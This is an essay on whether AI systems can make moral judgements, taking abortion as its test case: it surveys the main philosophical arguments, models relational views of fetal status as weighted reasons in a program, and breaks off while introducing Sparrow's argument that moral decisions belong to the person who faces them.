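# Can AI systems make moral judgements? Abortion and the limits of weighing reasons by computer

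## The question and the main arguments about abortion

People now ask language models, AI systems that are trained on text and answer in text, whether to break a promise, eat meat or end a pregnancy. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines that reason or act ethically, have also written programs that list and weigh the considerations on each side of a choice. Abortion is a hard test for any such program because philosophers still disagree about it after more than fifty years of debate in print, even though they have stated their arguments with unusual clarity.

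Abortion is the intentional ending of a pregnancy, by surgery or by medication. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Abortion* (2025), Elizabeth Harman separates the question of whether abortion is morally wrong from whether the law should restrict it. Someone can think an act is wrong and still want it to be legal. The arguments below concern the moral question.

### What "an AI makes a moral judgement" can mean

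A moral judgement is a judgement that an act is right, wrong, permissible or required. Predicting what people would say about the act is different, because a pollster can predict that most of a town will call it wrong without having an opinion herself.

In its weakest sense, the claim that an AI system makes moral judgements means only that it outputs verdicts, which a coin with "permissible" on one face and "wrong" on the other can also do. A more demanding claim is that the system reaches defensible verdicts for good reasons, like a student who works out an answer instead of copying it. The most demanding claim is that the system judges as an agent who is answerable for its judgements, as a doctor is for the advice she gives a patient. The patient can ask her to explain her advice and can blame her if she was careless, and she may come to regret what she said.

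Language models do output verdicts, so the dispute is about the two stronger claims. The philosophical arguments about abortion matter mostly for the claim about good reasons, because checking whether a machine has good reasons requires some view of what the good reasons are.

### Reasons, permissions and moral status

A reason is a fact that counts for or against an act. Your promise to meet a friend for lunch is a reason to go, and your child's fever is a reason to stay at home. The weight of a reason is its strength relative to other reasons. Most people would say that the fever outweighs the promise.

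An act is permissible if doing it is not wrong, required if not doing it is wrong, and forbidden if doing it is wrong. Taking the bus when you could walk is permissible. Repaying a loan is required, and stealing the money to repay it is forbidden. Many acts are optional, meaning that doing them and not doing them are both permissible, even if one is better than the other. Giving a kidney to a stranger is better than keeping it, but hardly anyone thinks keeping it is wrong. A program that always picks the act whose reasons weigh most has no obvious way to treat such acts as optional.

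A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can have duties to it. Kicking your neighbour's car wrongs only your neighbour, but kicking her dog wrongs the dog too. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), the opening chapter of a collection by Clarke, Zohny and Savulescu, quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia's definition, which says that a being has moral status if moral agents have obligations regarding it, it has interests, and the obligations are based at least partly on those interests. Most writers think ordinary adults have "full" moral status and animals have less, but they disagree about embryos and fetuses.

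The most familiar argument against abortion looks like something a computer could run. Thomson (1971), in *A Defense of Abortion*, sets it out before attacking it. On this argument, every person has a right to life, and the fetus is a person. The woman has a right to decide what happens in and to her body, but the right to life outweighs it, so abortion is wrong. A programmer would need to enter one fact about the fetus's status and a weight for each of the two rights. Each leading position in the debate changes what the programmer has to enter.

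### Full status from conception

Patrick Lee and Robert P. George defend the fact about status, and on their account it does nearly all the work. In *The Wrong of Abortion* (2005) they call the choice of abortion "objectively immoral". They mean the choice itself and leave open the guilt of the person who makes it, who may be acting on an honest mistake. Their case, together with what Lee has written elsewhere, comes to this:

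1. A human embryo is distinct from the sperm and the egg, is human, and is a whole organism. It is a human being at an early stage.
2. Every adult is the same individual who was once an embryo.
3. A human being has full moral status because of the kind of being it is, and so has it for as long as it exists.
4. Killing a being with full moral status is wrong in the way that killing you or me is wrong.

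Therefore abortion is wrong from conception onwards.

In *Unborn humans are persons with equal basic rights*, Lee explains the third premise using Thomas Aquinas's definition of a person as an individual substance with a rational nature. Lee holds that an embryo already has that nature and only needs time to actualize it. Beckwith, writing about Lee's work, calls this the substance view.

Some critics dispute the first premise. *Zygotes are Persisting Organisms* defends it even for the one-cell embryo, but lists philosophers who date the start of a human organism anywhere from four days after conception to birth. One popular date is about fourteen days, when an embryo can no longer split into twins. Using that date instead of conception would change little in practice, since few women know by then that they are pregnant.

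The third premise is easier to challenge. DeGrazia (2008), in *Must We Have Full Moral Status Throughout Our Existence?*, questions the step from "I was once a fetus" to "I had full moral status as a fetus". An individual can lack a status early in life and gain it later, as children gain the right to vote. *Are human embryos Kantian persons?* quotes the philosopher Allen Wood, who compares the claim that a being is a person because it belongs to a rational species to the claim that children are already adults because mature members of their species are adults.

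Defenders of the substance view reply that a being can have a capacity by nature before it can exercise it. A newborn cannot reason and will not for a long time, yet killing it is gravely wrong. If that delay does not deprive the newborn of moral standing, they see no reason why a longer delay should deprive the embryo of it. The strength of this reply depends on whether anyone can explain in some other way why killing newborns is wrong.

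A programmer who accepted the argument would enter only one yes-or-no fact, whether the embryo or fetus is a human being. If the answer were yes, there would be little left to weigh. Embryology might establish when the answer becomes yes, but no embryology textbook contains the third premise, so a person has to add it.

### Persons and human beings

Mary Anne Warren thinks that the word "human" hides a gap in arguments of this kind. In one sense it means a member of the species, and in another it means a full member of the moral community. Warren, in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* (1973, reprinted in 1996), imagines a space traveller who meets utterly unfamiliar beings and has to decide whether they are people or something he may eat. Their genes would not help him. He would look for other things, and Warren lists five: consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication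 on indefinitely many topics, and self-awareness. Her argument is then:

1. All persons, and only persons, have full moral rights.
2. A being with none of the five traits is certainly not a person.
3. A fetus has none of them, except that late in pregnancy it may feel pain and have a rudimentary consciousness.
4. The rights of an actual person always outweigh whatever rights a potential person has.

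Therefore abortion is permissible at every stage.

To support the fourth premise, Warren imagines that alien scientists capture the traveller. They plan to break up his body and grow several hundred thousand new people from the cells. Warren holds that he may escape, and that he would still be allowed to if the scientists wanted only a day of his freedom.

The objection that has troubled Warren's readers most is that if her argument permits late abortion, it seems to permit infanticide too, since newborns are hardly more person-like than fetuses shortly before birth. In a 1982 postscript, she accepted that killing a newborn is not murder but argued that it is nearly always wrong. Newborns are so close to being persons that killing one needs a very strong justification, as killing a chimpanzee or a dolphin does. Other people want to adopt them or would pay for their care. And after birth the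 child's survival no longer threatens the woman's life or health, so she no longer has the grounds she had for refusing to sustain it.

Furlan (2022) argues in *Mary Anne Warren and the Boundaries of the Moral Community* that Warren's attempt to protect newborns creates problems for her position. Her later work admits infants to the moral community because they are sentient and because others empathise with them and care about them. Some fetuses also meet those conditions. Warren can still point to the real difference that birth makes to the woman's body. But much of her case for protecting newborns now depends on how other people relate to them, which fits poorly with a list of traits that can be checked in each being separately.

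A program that followed the 1973 argument would contain a checklist for personhood and a rule that the rights of actual persons take precedence over those of potential persons. The rule is stronger than any numerical weight because no number of potential persons could outweigh one actual person. Warren also thought that self-aware robots or computers, if anyone built them, would be people in the fullest sense, so a computer running this program might one day qualify as a person itself.

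### The loss of a future

In *Why Abortion is Immoral*, Marquis (1989) tries to do without the notion of a person. He starts from the undisputed claim that killing you is wrong and asks why. Your friends' grief cannot be the main explanation, because killing a hermit is wrong too. He concludes that killing you is wrong mainly because you lose all the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would have filled the rest of your life.

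1. What makes killing an adult seriously wrong, unless something justifies it, is that it deprives the victim of a valuable future.
2. Abortion deprives a typical fetus of a future like ours.
3. A feature that is enough to make one killing wrong is enough to make another wrong.

Therefore abortion is seriously wrong unless something justifies it.

The argument has attractions even for people who dislike its conclusion. It directly explains why killing infants is wrong. It does not favour our species, since an alien or an animal might have a future like ours, and it does not condemn euthanasia for someone whose future holds only pain. In *An Argument That Abortion Is Wrong*, Marquis also sets aside the hard cases of abortion after rape and abortion in the first fourteen days.

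Marquis says his argument does not condemn contraception, because contraception has no victim. Before fertilisation there are an egg and hundreds of millions of sperm, and nothing singles out one combination as the thing that loses a future. Alastair Norcross, in *Killing, Abortion, and Contraception* (1990), challenged this reply by focusing on the sperm and egg taken together, which he thought the most promising candidate for a victim.

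A stronger objection is that an early fetus has no psychological ties to its future, whereas an adult will remember today and may carry out the plans she has now. Harman describes Jeff McMahan's view that a future good matters to a being now only in proportion to its psychological connection with the later self who would enjoy it. On that view, an early fetus has almost no present interest in the long life that abortion prevents.

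Marquis answers a related objection, that killing is wrong because it ends experiences already under way. He argues that killing a patient with a good future is equally wrong whether she has spent the last month in agony, in a coma or quite happily, so past experience doesn't explain why killing her is wrong. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks killing is wrong only if the victim has had experiences. It is weaker against McMahan, because a patient who comes out of a coma has her old memories and intentions, while a fetus has none to recover.

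Of the five positions, Marquis's is the best suited to a system that weighs reasons, because it specifies both how strong the reason against abortion is and what could match it. He holds that this reason is as strong as the reason against killing an adult, and that it could be matched only if not aborting would lead to a loss at least as great.

### A right to life and the use of another's body

Thomson grants her opponents their premise about personhood and denies that the conclusion follows. Imagine waking up in a hospital bed. A society of music lovers has kidnapped you and plugged a famous violinist into your kidneys. He has a fatal ailment, nobody else has the right blood type, and in nine months he will be well. If you unplug yourself, he dies. The director of the hospital is sorry about the kidnapping, but points out that the violinist is a person and that a right to life outweighs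 your right to decide what happens to your body. Thomson expects you to find this outrageous, and argues from there:

1. You may unplug yourself, although the violinist is a person with a right to life.
2. So a right to life does not include a right to the use of someone else's body. It is a right not to be killed unjustly.
3. Abortion is an unjust killing only if the fetus has a right to the use of the woman's body.
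4. In at least some pregnancies, most clearly after rape, it has no such right.
5. Nobody has to make very large sacrifices to keep alive someone who has no right to them.

Therefore some abortions are permissible even if the fetus is a person from conception.

In this argument, Thomson never claims that the woman's reasons are heavier. When she discusses pregnancies that threaten the woman's life, she asks whether we should add the woman's right to control her body to her right to life, so that the sum outweighs the fetus's right to life, but she then argues differently. On her view, the violinist has no claim to your kidneys, even though he may need them far more than you need the nine months. She finds it shocking to suppose that a person's rights should fade as they get harder to respect.

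The burden of helping does affect whether a refusal is decent. If the violinist needed you for only an hour, refusing would be indecent, though still not unjust. Thomson says the same of a woman who wants an abortion in the seventh month to avoid postponing a trip abroad. She says we must all be Minimally Decent Samaritans, but nine months of pregnancy usually requires much more than that.

However, you did nothing to end up beside the violinist, whereas a woman who chooses to have sex knows that she may become pregnant. Boonin (1997) calls this the responsibility objection. Thomson replies that knowingly running a risk does not give away a right. If you open a window on a stuffy day and a burglar climbs in, he has no right to stay, and neither does a "people-seed" that drifts through a defect in the best mesh screen you could buy and takes root in the carpet. The comparison is persuasive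 when contraception failed but less so when the couple used none, and Thomson leaves open the possibility that the fetus sometimes has a right to use the woman's body.

Another objection is that unplugging someone withdraws help, while abortion kills. Philosophers still disagree about whether this distinction applies to pregnancy. The University at Buffalo's *Interdisciplinary Activities* (2026) includes a discussion of a paper by Kingma and Woollard on whether a woman can do harm to her fetus in the standard sense. Two of the commentators, Phil Reed and David Hershenov, doubt that the fetus's dependence on her is enough to make pregnancy a special case.

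Harman points out that Thomson and Marquis do not directly disagree, though teachers often assign them as opponents. Marquis concludes that there is a strong reason against abortion, which Thomson concedes at the start, and he does not argue that this reason must prevail over a woman's claim to her own body. A programmer could therefore give Marquis's reason its full weight and still have to answer Thomson's question. The woman's right limits the weighing because, before comparing any losses, the program must establish whether the fetus has a claim to what it needs.

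### Character instead of rights

Hursthouse (1991), in *Virtue Theory and Abortion*, sets aside the two usual topics, the woman's rights and the status of the fetus. A woman who has a right to end her pregnancy can still exercise it cruelly or selfishly, so the right does not settle whether she acts well. Hursthouse also doubts that good people have ever had to wait for philosophers to resolve the status of the fetus. They need only the familiar facts that pregnancy lasts about nine months, that it usually ends in the birth of a child, and that parents tend to love their children passionately.

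1. An act is right if and only if it is what a virtuous person would do in the circumstances, and a virtue is a character trait that a human being needs in order to live well.
2. A virtuous person takes the cutting off of a new human life seriously and understands the worth of parenthood.
3. Some decisions to abort show callousness or a shallow idea of what life is for, and others show no fault of that kind.

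Therefore some abortions are wrong and others are right.

Hursthouse argues largely through examples. A woman worn out by childbearing, or one who fears that another baby would make her a worse mother to the children she has, need not show any vice in choosing abortion. Someone who avoids parenthood only to go on "having a good time" probably does. She applies the same standards to men who press their partners to abort. She adds that guilt can be appropriate even when the decision is right, if the woman faced it because of a failing such as irresponsibility.

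Hursthouse says the major criticism of her theory is that it is all assertion. Another virtue theorist could start from different views about what is worthwhile and reach a different conclusion. *Abortion and Virtue Ethics*, for example, uses the same kind of theory to support a near absolute prohibition. Kornegay (2011) argues in *Hursthouse's Virtue Ethics and Abortion* that the status of the fetus does play a part in Hursthouse's account, even though Hursthouse says it is irrelevant.

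Hursthouse replies that her critics are wrong to expect a moral theory to supply rules that any clever adolescent could apply, because acting well is harder than that. She observes that there are young geniuses in mathematics but rarely, if ever, in morals, and takes this to suggest that moral knowledge depends on experience of life. She also asks who would take advice about an abortion from someone with no views on what matters in life. Her reply explains why thoughtful people go on disagreeing, but it does not help an onlooker decide between Hursthouse and the virtue theorist who would prohibit nearly all abortions.

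Her view would require a program to assess character. Two women could have the same medical history and income, and one might decide well and the other badly. The program would need information about each woman's reasons, and it would have to recognise callousness, which already takes moral judgement.

### Disagreement about what counts as a reason

All five positions can accept that, if the pregnancy continues, the fetus will probably go on to live a life much like other people's. Marquis treats this fact as nearly decisive. Warren treats it as a reason against destroying a fetus wantonly, but one that can never override the rights of an actual person. Lee and George do not need it, because their argument depends on what the embryo already is. Thomson can grant its full importance and still deny that it gives anyone a claim to a woman's body, and Hursthouse would ask what sort of person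 could dismiss it. Adjusting the weights would not settle the dispute, because they disagree about which facts are reasons at all, and some of them also deny that weighing is the right way to use those reasons.

Lee and George, like Warren in her 1973 paper, give an individualist account, on which a being's moral status depends only on its own properties. Defenders of a relational account object that moral status, or what we owe a being, depends at least partly on its relations to persons, so a program cannot determine it from the fetus's properties alone. A second objection is that the decision belongs to the person who faces it, and a machine's verdict cannot replace her own. The third is that reasons cannot be added together like numbers, because the force of one can change depending on which others are present.

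## The view that moral status arises from obligations among persons

Lee and George hold that an embryo's moral status depends on what kind of thing it is, while Warren's 1973 account bases it on what the embryo can do. Neither account gives a reason to ask whether anyone planned the pregnancy or what the pregnant woman has decided, but defenders of relational accounts think these questions matter.

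Most people accept that relations affect what we owe. You owe your child meals and school shoes that you do not owe the child next door, although both have the same moral status. A bold relational account holds that relations can give a being its status, while a more cautious one holds only that they can create obligations towards a being, whatever its status. Someone can accept the cautious account and still be an individualist about status.

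The argument that relations matter to moral status starts from how people respond to early pregnancies. Milford (2023) notes that most people in Western countries want abortion to be easily available, though not at any time or for any reason. Yet people also mourn miscarriages and are outraged when an attack on a pregnant woman kills her fetus. The US Unborn Victims of Violence Act of 2004 treats an unborn child as a possible victim of crime but makes an exception for abortion. Either these attitudes are confused, or two fetuses at the same stage of development can differ morally.

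### A status that depends on the future

Harman (1999), in *Creation Ethics*, argues that two early fetuses can differ in moral status even if they are at the same stage and in the same health. She imagines a woman, Katherine, who thinks that nothing morally significant happens in an early abortion. Katherine also thinks that a couple with a wanted pregnancy are right to love the fetus from the start, and that something it is right to love must have some moral status. These views seem inconsistent, but they conflict only if early fetuses at the same stage and in the same health must have the same status, which Harman denies.

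Harman uses "early fetus" to mean one that does not yet have any property, such as consciousness, that would give it moral status by itself. She leaves open whether this stage lasts a few weeks or several months. Her Actual Future Principle is that an early fetus has some moral status if it will become a person, and none if it will die while still an early fetus. Unlike a fetus that dies early, one that will become a person is the beginning of someone who will matter fully, and Harman takes this as a good reason to think that it matters now. She also assumes that early abortion could need justifying only if the fetus that dies has moral status. It follows that early abortion, as such, needs no moral justification.

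Harman's principle is still individualist, although it may not look it. She proposes that a thing's nature depends on all the intrinsic properties it ever has, including future ones, and other people's plans are not among these. She considers and rejects a rival principle, on which an early fetus has status whenever the woman is planning to carry it to term. A woman might be set on an abortion one day, let a friend talk her out of it the next, and change her mind again a week later. The fetus would gain and then lose status without changing in any way itself, which Harman finds absurd.

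Harman's own principle has a consequence that is almost as odd. The fetus had moral status all along if the woman continues the pregnancy and it becomes a person, but it never had any if she ends the pregnancy. On this view, her choice determines the fetus's present moral status, whereas most choices affect only the future.

Harman considers the complaint that on her principle "you just can't lose", because an abortion removes the status that would have counted against it. She accepts that early abortion is always permissible on her principle. But she denies that it would have been wrong to abort a fetus that was in fact carried to term. We have to judge that abortion by the status the fetus would have had if aborted, and it would have had none, because it would have had no future as a person.

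Opponents of abortion have not found this reassuring. ERLC, a Southern Baptist public policy body, objects that the embryo must live to acquire the faculties that matter, so killing it guarantees that it never had moral status. A writer in the online journal Public Discourse thought Harman's view was probably coherent and urged fellow opponents of abortion to give it an intellectually credible answer.

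Harman has since broadened the principle. In her doctoral thesis, *Moral Status* (2003), she holds that a living thing has moral status if and only if it is conscious at some time. In a lecture, *Loving Someone Whose Death Wouldn't Matter* (2024), she describes the 1999 principle as a more limited version of her later view. She argues there that love helps to show that some early fetuses have moral status, but does not show that there is a strong moral reason against abortion.

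### Grief after a miscarriage

Suppose a couple decide to have a child and the woman miscarries at eight weeks. Harman says it is understandable that they are upset, because something terrible has happened to them, but that they should not mourn the fetus as they would a person. In Harman's view, they loved it because they falsely believed it was the beginning of their child.

Chambers, in *It's Complicated* (2020), replies that this misdescribes their grief. After the miscarriage, the couple know that the fetus will never become their child, and that is part of what they are grieving for. They have no false belief about the future. It would also be strange if two couples had the same evidence and loved their fetuses equally, but only the couple whose fetus happened to survive loved appropriately.

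This argument assumes that grief includes a judgement about the value of what someone has lost, and that the judgement is sound in these cases. But the grief may be for something else. Alison Reiheld's *Miscarriage as a Liminal Event* quotes research finding that women who lose a pregnancy sometimes grieve for a relationship the pregnancy made possible, rather than for the fetus for its own sake. Chambers agrees that such grief has several parts, and argues only that the fetus can be one of its proper objects. Still, the couple's grief is weaker evidence of the fetus's value to the extent that they are grieving for the parenthood they expected.

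Another of Chambers's cases, which does not rely on emotions, concerns a woman who decides to carry her pregnancy to term but drinks heavily. If the child is born with an injury, Harman can say that the drinking was wrong because it harmed a being with moral status. If the drinking causes a miscarriage, Harman's principle implies that the fetus never had moral status and that the woman did nothing wrong, though she may be to blame for acting against her own beliefs. Chambers finds this verdict odd and concludes that the woman's obligation begins when she decides to continue the pregnancy, and that the fetus's later death cannot cancel it.

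The drinking case is more persuasive than the argument from grief, but Harman could reply that the woman's drinking is wrong because she risks injuring a child who will be born. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light acts wrongly because of the risk, even if the road turns out to be empty. This explanation would not give any standing to the fetus that died.

### Deciding to create a person

Chambers's own account begins with what a woman takes on when she decides to have a child.

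1. A woman who conceives on purpose, or who decides to continue a pregnancy she did not plan, makes the creation of a person her aim. Chambers calls this her "productive end".
2. Adopting an end commits her to the means, so the end limits what she may do while she pursues it.
3. A book or a garden is also something people set out to make, but a person will matter for her own sake. The limits in this case are therefore moral ones.
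4. Once there is an early fetus that is the first stage of that person, the limits apply to how she treats it.

Therefore, an early fetus has moral standing in relation to anyone who has it as a productive end, even if it has no moral status of its own.

Chambers says "in relation to" because the decision binds the person who made it, and her partner if he made it too. Chambers does not claim that it gives the fetus a status that everyone has to recognise. Pregnancy alone creates no such obligation, so a woman who has not decided to continue does not yet have one. Love does not create the obligation either. In Chambers's view, the couple's love is appropriate because the fetus should already matter to them.

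Harman's objection about changing one's mind seems to threaten this account too. Chambers answers it by distinguishing a decision from an intention. If you intend to buy a house, you can drop the idea tomorrow. Once you have made an offer on one, you can still withdraw, but you may lose a deposit and should have a reason. A woman who has committed herself to creating a person can also stop, but her reason has to reflect the value of what she had begun.

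Prospective parents may learn that the fetus has Tay-Sachs disease, or that continuing the pregnancy would seriously endanger the woman's health. Chambers thinks they can then decide on an abortion out of love for the fetus, and can regret it afterwards while still believing they were right. Harman instead explains regret after an abortion as sorrow for the life the woman might have had as a mother. Chambers's explanation fits better when the couple had planned the pregnancy and say they regret what happened to the fetus.

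### Being called into personhood

Hilde Lindemann makes a bolder claim, that personhood is a social practice. In *What Child Is This?*, she writes about her sister Carla, who was born with severe hydrocephaly, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Carla could not lift her head or speak, and she died at eighteen months. She would have failed every test of personhood based on individual abilities, such as rational reflection or self-awareness. Her family nevertheless made her a daughter, a sister and a playmate by treating her as all three and telling stories about her. Lindemann calls this "holding" someone in personhood.

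The practice has four parts: a human being has mental states, her body expresses them, other people recognise what it expresses, and they respond to her as a person. The family cat cannot take part because it does not share a human form of life, even though it could do far more than Carla. An anencephalic baby, born without most of its brain, cannot take part because it has no mental states for anyone to recognise. Lindemann's account is therefore not purely relational, since it also requires the individual to have mental states.

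Lindemann thinks that others can begin to call a fetus into personhood during pregnancy, but that fetuses are not yet persons, because they are hidden and other people can hardly recognise or respond to them. A family that wants the child gives the fetus an identity in advance, and whether this becomes the identity of a person depends on how the pregnancy ends. She adds that better ultrasound images may extend the practice to earlier stages.

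Milford goes further, arguing that a wanted fetus can become a person before birth. The parents give it a nickname such as Bean, announce it to their friends and prepare a room. Milford thinks these acts together create a person, though none does so alone. *Pregnancy as a Developing Relationship* (1996), a doctoral dissertation, falls between these positions. It describes the fetus as possibly a person in a "social" sense, as someone's expected son or daughter, but not a full person. By continuing or ending the pregnancy, the woman determines whether the fetus becomes a person in this sense.

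Warren also moved some way towards a relational view. Her 1997 book *Moral Status* replaced her single test of 1973 with several principles. Moral agents have rights because of what they can do. Infants and other sentient human beings who are not moral agents have full status too. In a passage that Furlan quotes, Warren says that denying them status would be impractical and emotionally abhorrent. She argues that we have to value young children if we want there to be human beings in the future and want them to have good lives, and that instinct, reason and culture together lead most of us to do so. Her account is mixed because sentience is a property of the infant, while the reasons for giving sentient infants full status come from what a human community needs and cares about.

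### What persons can demand of one another

Contractualists offer a more general reason to think that morality depends on relations. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Stephen Darwall emphasizes demands in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). If a stranger is standing on your foot, you could tell him that pain is bad and that he can stop some of it. You could also demand that he move, because it is your foot and he has no right to stand on it. For Darwall, moral obligations are what persons have the authority to demand of each other in this second way, and we hold each other accountable for meeting them.

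If this is right, wrongness depends on what people can justify to one another, so examining a fetus could not reveal that killing it is wrong, just as examining your foot would not reveal that the stranger must move. But contractualism so far leaves open who is included. Neither a fetus nor a newborn can make demands or reject principles. Someone else could object on their behalf, as a guardian does for a child in court, but deciding which beings are entitled to a guardian raises the question of moral status again. Scanlon includes human beings who will never be able to reason, partly because of our relation to them as beings born to human parents.

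*Regarding Life at the Beginning*, in The New Atlantis, discusses the philosopher James Mumford, who thinks this question about the boundary comes first. The newcomer in a pregnancy is hidden, and someone has to recognise it as falling "within my sphere of concern". An agreement among people who can already see and answer one another is a poor model for that recognition.

Contractualism supports the claim that wrongness arises among persons, but it does not by itself support the claim that moral status does. A contractualist can therefore agree with Lee and George that every human being has moral status from conception, or with Warren in 1973 that only persons have it.

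### Objections to relational accounts

Many people will find it intolerable that a fetus should matter only if somebody wants it, since we would never say this about a child. Chambers has a limited answer, which is that the account adds a kind of standing without ruling out that all early fetuses also have some status of their own. Chambers assumes for the sake of argument that they do not, as does Harman, who acknowledges that she offers no argument to persuade a conservative of her principle. Someone who accepts Lee and George's argument can therefore agree that parents who planned a pregnancy have special duties and still think that every woman has a duty not to kill the fetus.

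Chambers's principle also has difficulty with strangers. Suppose a man attacks a pregnant woman and the fetus dies. He plainly wrongs her and destroys something she had committed herself to creating. But the fetus was never his productive end, so the principle does not explain how he could owe anything to the fetus itself.

Newborns raise the same worry more sharply. If moral status depends on relationships, a baby nobody has chosen to raise seems to have no protection. Lindemann replies that everyone, family or stranger, has a duty to hold a human being in personhood whenever that human being can take part in the practice. Singh, in *Fetuses, Newborns, and Parental Responsibility*, draws the line at birth, arguing that a newborn is the proper object of parental responsibility and a fetus is not, so one can accept abortion and still condemn infanticide. *Parental Responsibilities and Moral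 Status* argues in response that the relationship between parent and child continues one that began during pregnancy, which would make birth a less important boundary.

Porter (2012), in *The Moral Status of Babies and Our Obligations to Them*, examines two leading relational arguments for the importance of birth and concludes that neither works, although relationships can change the moral quality of an act by changing its context. Warren's later book does not fully remove the worry about unwanted babies, since Furlan reports that she still urged tolerance towards parents who choose early infanticide as the lesser evil. Lindemann's reply does protect the unwanted baby, but through a duty that holds whether or not anyone has formed a relationship with the child.

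Chambers can accept that one parent may be committed and the other not. If the father has taken on obligations and the mother has not, the fetus has standing in relation to him but not yet in relation to her, and his commitment does not bind her. Disagreement is a harder problem for Milford, because on that account the fetus either is or is not a person, and a father or a whole community might treat it as one against the woman's wishes. Milford therefore ranks people by closeness. The pregnant woman comes first and has the final say, followed by her partner, close family, friends and neighbours, and then everyone else.

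The ranking gives a clear answer, but feelings of closeness alone cannot justify it, since a devoted father might care more about the fetus than the pregnant woman does. Milford also points to the woman's physical closeness to the fetus, which is a better reason and returns to Thomson's point that the pregnancy takes place in the woman's body.

The deepest objection is that obligations presuppose status. A promise to a friend creates a new obligation, but your friend mattered before you promised. You cannot come to owe something to a chair by making plans for it. It is therefore unclear how a decision could create an obligation to a being with no status of its own. Chambers replies that the obligation comes from the activity of people whose standing is not in doubt, and that it is directed towards the person they are creating. But Chambers also says that a woman whose negligence causes the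 fetus's death has acted wrongly with respect to it, yet may have wronged no one. This sounds more like an obligation about the fetus than one owed to it. Such an obligation can still make an act wrong, but it does not give the fetus moral status in the usual sense.

Parental obligations also might not come from a decision. A man who never wanted to be a father still seems to owe something to a child he fathered. Porter argues that such obligations come from causing a child to exist, not from volunteering. On this view, a woman with an unplanned pregnancy might have obligations before she has decided anything, and Porter has to address the worry that this would make abortion impermissible.

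### Relations as inputs and choices that create reasons

The claim that a machine cannot look up moral status and weigh it has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that a program that knows only the fetus's properties will miss relations that matter. This is a good criticism, but a programmer can meet it by adding facts about whether the couple planned the pregnancy, whether the woman has committed herself to continuing it, and whether anyone else has. Relations are not a special obstacle, since a program can let one fact change the weight of another. The program would have to rely on what the woman tells it, and the line between hoping for a child and being committed to one is not sharp, but a human adviser faces both difficulties too.

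In the strong version, the woman's choice creates the reason that advice about that choice would need to weigh. Suppose two women are each eight weeks pregnant with a healthy fetus. Assume, as Chambers does, that an early fetus has no status of its own, and that a commitment to continue the pregnancy creates an obligation. To use invented numbers, the obligation has a weight of 6, and each woman's other reasons together favour ending the pregnancy with a weight of 4. Ending it is wrong if the obligation outweighs those other reasons.

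Ana committed herself two weeks ago and now has doubts. The program compares 6 with 4 and reports that ending the pregnancy would be wrong. If her doctor then found a serious danger to her health that raised her reasons for ending it from 4 to 9, the program would report that she may end it. The program treats her commitment, a fact about the past, like any other input.

Beth has not decided whether to continue her pregnancy and asks the program what she should do. Let *c* be 1 if she commits to continuing and 0 if she does not, so that the obligation has a weight of 6*c*. If *c* is 1, the obligation outweighs her other reasons and ending the pregnancy is wrong. If *c* is 0, there is no obligation and ending it is permissible. Either choice is consistent with the reasons that exist once she has made it. The program can report both results, but it cannot use the obligation to select one, because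 *c* is what Beth is trying to decide.

A careless programmer could hide this problem by giving *c* a default value, but the answer would then not rest on anything about the woman who asked. If *c* starts at 0, the program's output for every undecided woman will be that she has no obligation to the fetus and that her other reasons favour an abortion. If it starts at 1, the output for the same women will be that an abortion would be wrong.

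Jensen (2011), in *Decisions, Moral Status, and the Early Fetus*, raises a similar difficulty for Harman. If the decision determines the fetus's status, a woman cannot decide rationally without begging the question. Since rational decisions about abortion do seem possible, Jensen concludes that she must be able to settle the status first. This goes too far, because you can decide sensibly whether to make a promise even though the duty to keep it cannot be your reason for making it. Before promising to meet a friend for lunch, you can ask whether you have the time and want to go. Similarly, Beth can ask whether she is ready for a lifetime of responsibility to a child, and a program could help her think about that. A friend or a doctor could not use the obligation to choose for her either, so the strong version describes a limit on all advice, not just advice from computers.

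Chambers's account supports the weak version for women like Ana and the strong version for women like Beth. The 1996 dissertation also fits the strong version, because on its account the woman gives the fetus social personhood by continuing the pregnancy. Milford's account fits the strong version too, at least for the pregnant woman's own attitude, though the attitudes of partners and relatives would be ordinary inputs. Warren's later principles and Singh's line at birth support only the weak version, since one woman's choice does not change what a community values or whether a child has been born. Porter's causal account also supports only the weak version, because who caused the pregnancy is already settled when someone asks for advice.

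Lindemann mostly supports the weak version, but she adds a difficulty about exceptions. Parents should care for their children, yet terrible and untreatable suffering may be a reason to stop a child's treatment. Following the philosophers Mark Lance and Margaret Little, she holds that no algorithm determines when such a generalisation stops applying, and that recognising the exceptions takes skill. This counts against a program made of fixed rules, but it leaves open whether a system could learn the skill from examples.

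Harman's view fits neither version neatly. On her principle, the choice determines the fetus's status, but that status never makes an early abortion wrong, so a program could advise Beth that abortion is permissible without information about what she will choose. Her choice does matter for other acts, such as smoking. If Beth smokes and then continues the pregnancy, she may harm a being with moral status, and Harman says that a woman who is unsure whether she will continue must not smoke. Harman also thinks there is something gravely wrong with letting a pregnancy go on without moral deliberation, so a program that followed her view would offer the most guidance to a woman who was continuing her pregnancy without such deliberation.

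Lee and George would reject the assumption that Beth's fetus has no status of its own. If the program instead included a reason against ending the pregnancy as strong as the reason against killing an adult, a reason of strength 4 would be far too weak to outweigh it. Ending the pregnancy would then be wrong whether or not Beth had committed herself.

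## The objection that a moral decision belongs to the person who faces it

Suppose a program had every fact it needed about Beth, the undecided woman in the earlier example, and those facts settled what she ought to do. She might still be wrong to let the program decide for her. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) gives the fullest argument for this view, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Sparrow does not discuss abortion, but his argument applies to it.

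On this view, the decision belongs to the person who faces it, but she can still decide wrongly. A juror, for example, has to reach her own verdict and can still convict an innocent man. People who think abortion is always wrong and people who think it is always permissible can therefore both accept the objection.

### Three people who need help

Sparrow compares three cases. In the first, Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he has often put his own family and friends first. He left no instructions, so Adam, his only child, has to decide about his care. If the doctors stop treating Zack, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality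 of life.

Adam loves his father and does not know what to do. A friend tells him about an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists. It very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of experts would give. Adam enters the details, follows the recommendation and sleeps well that night.

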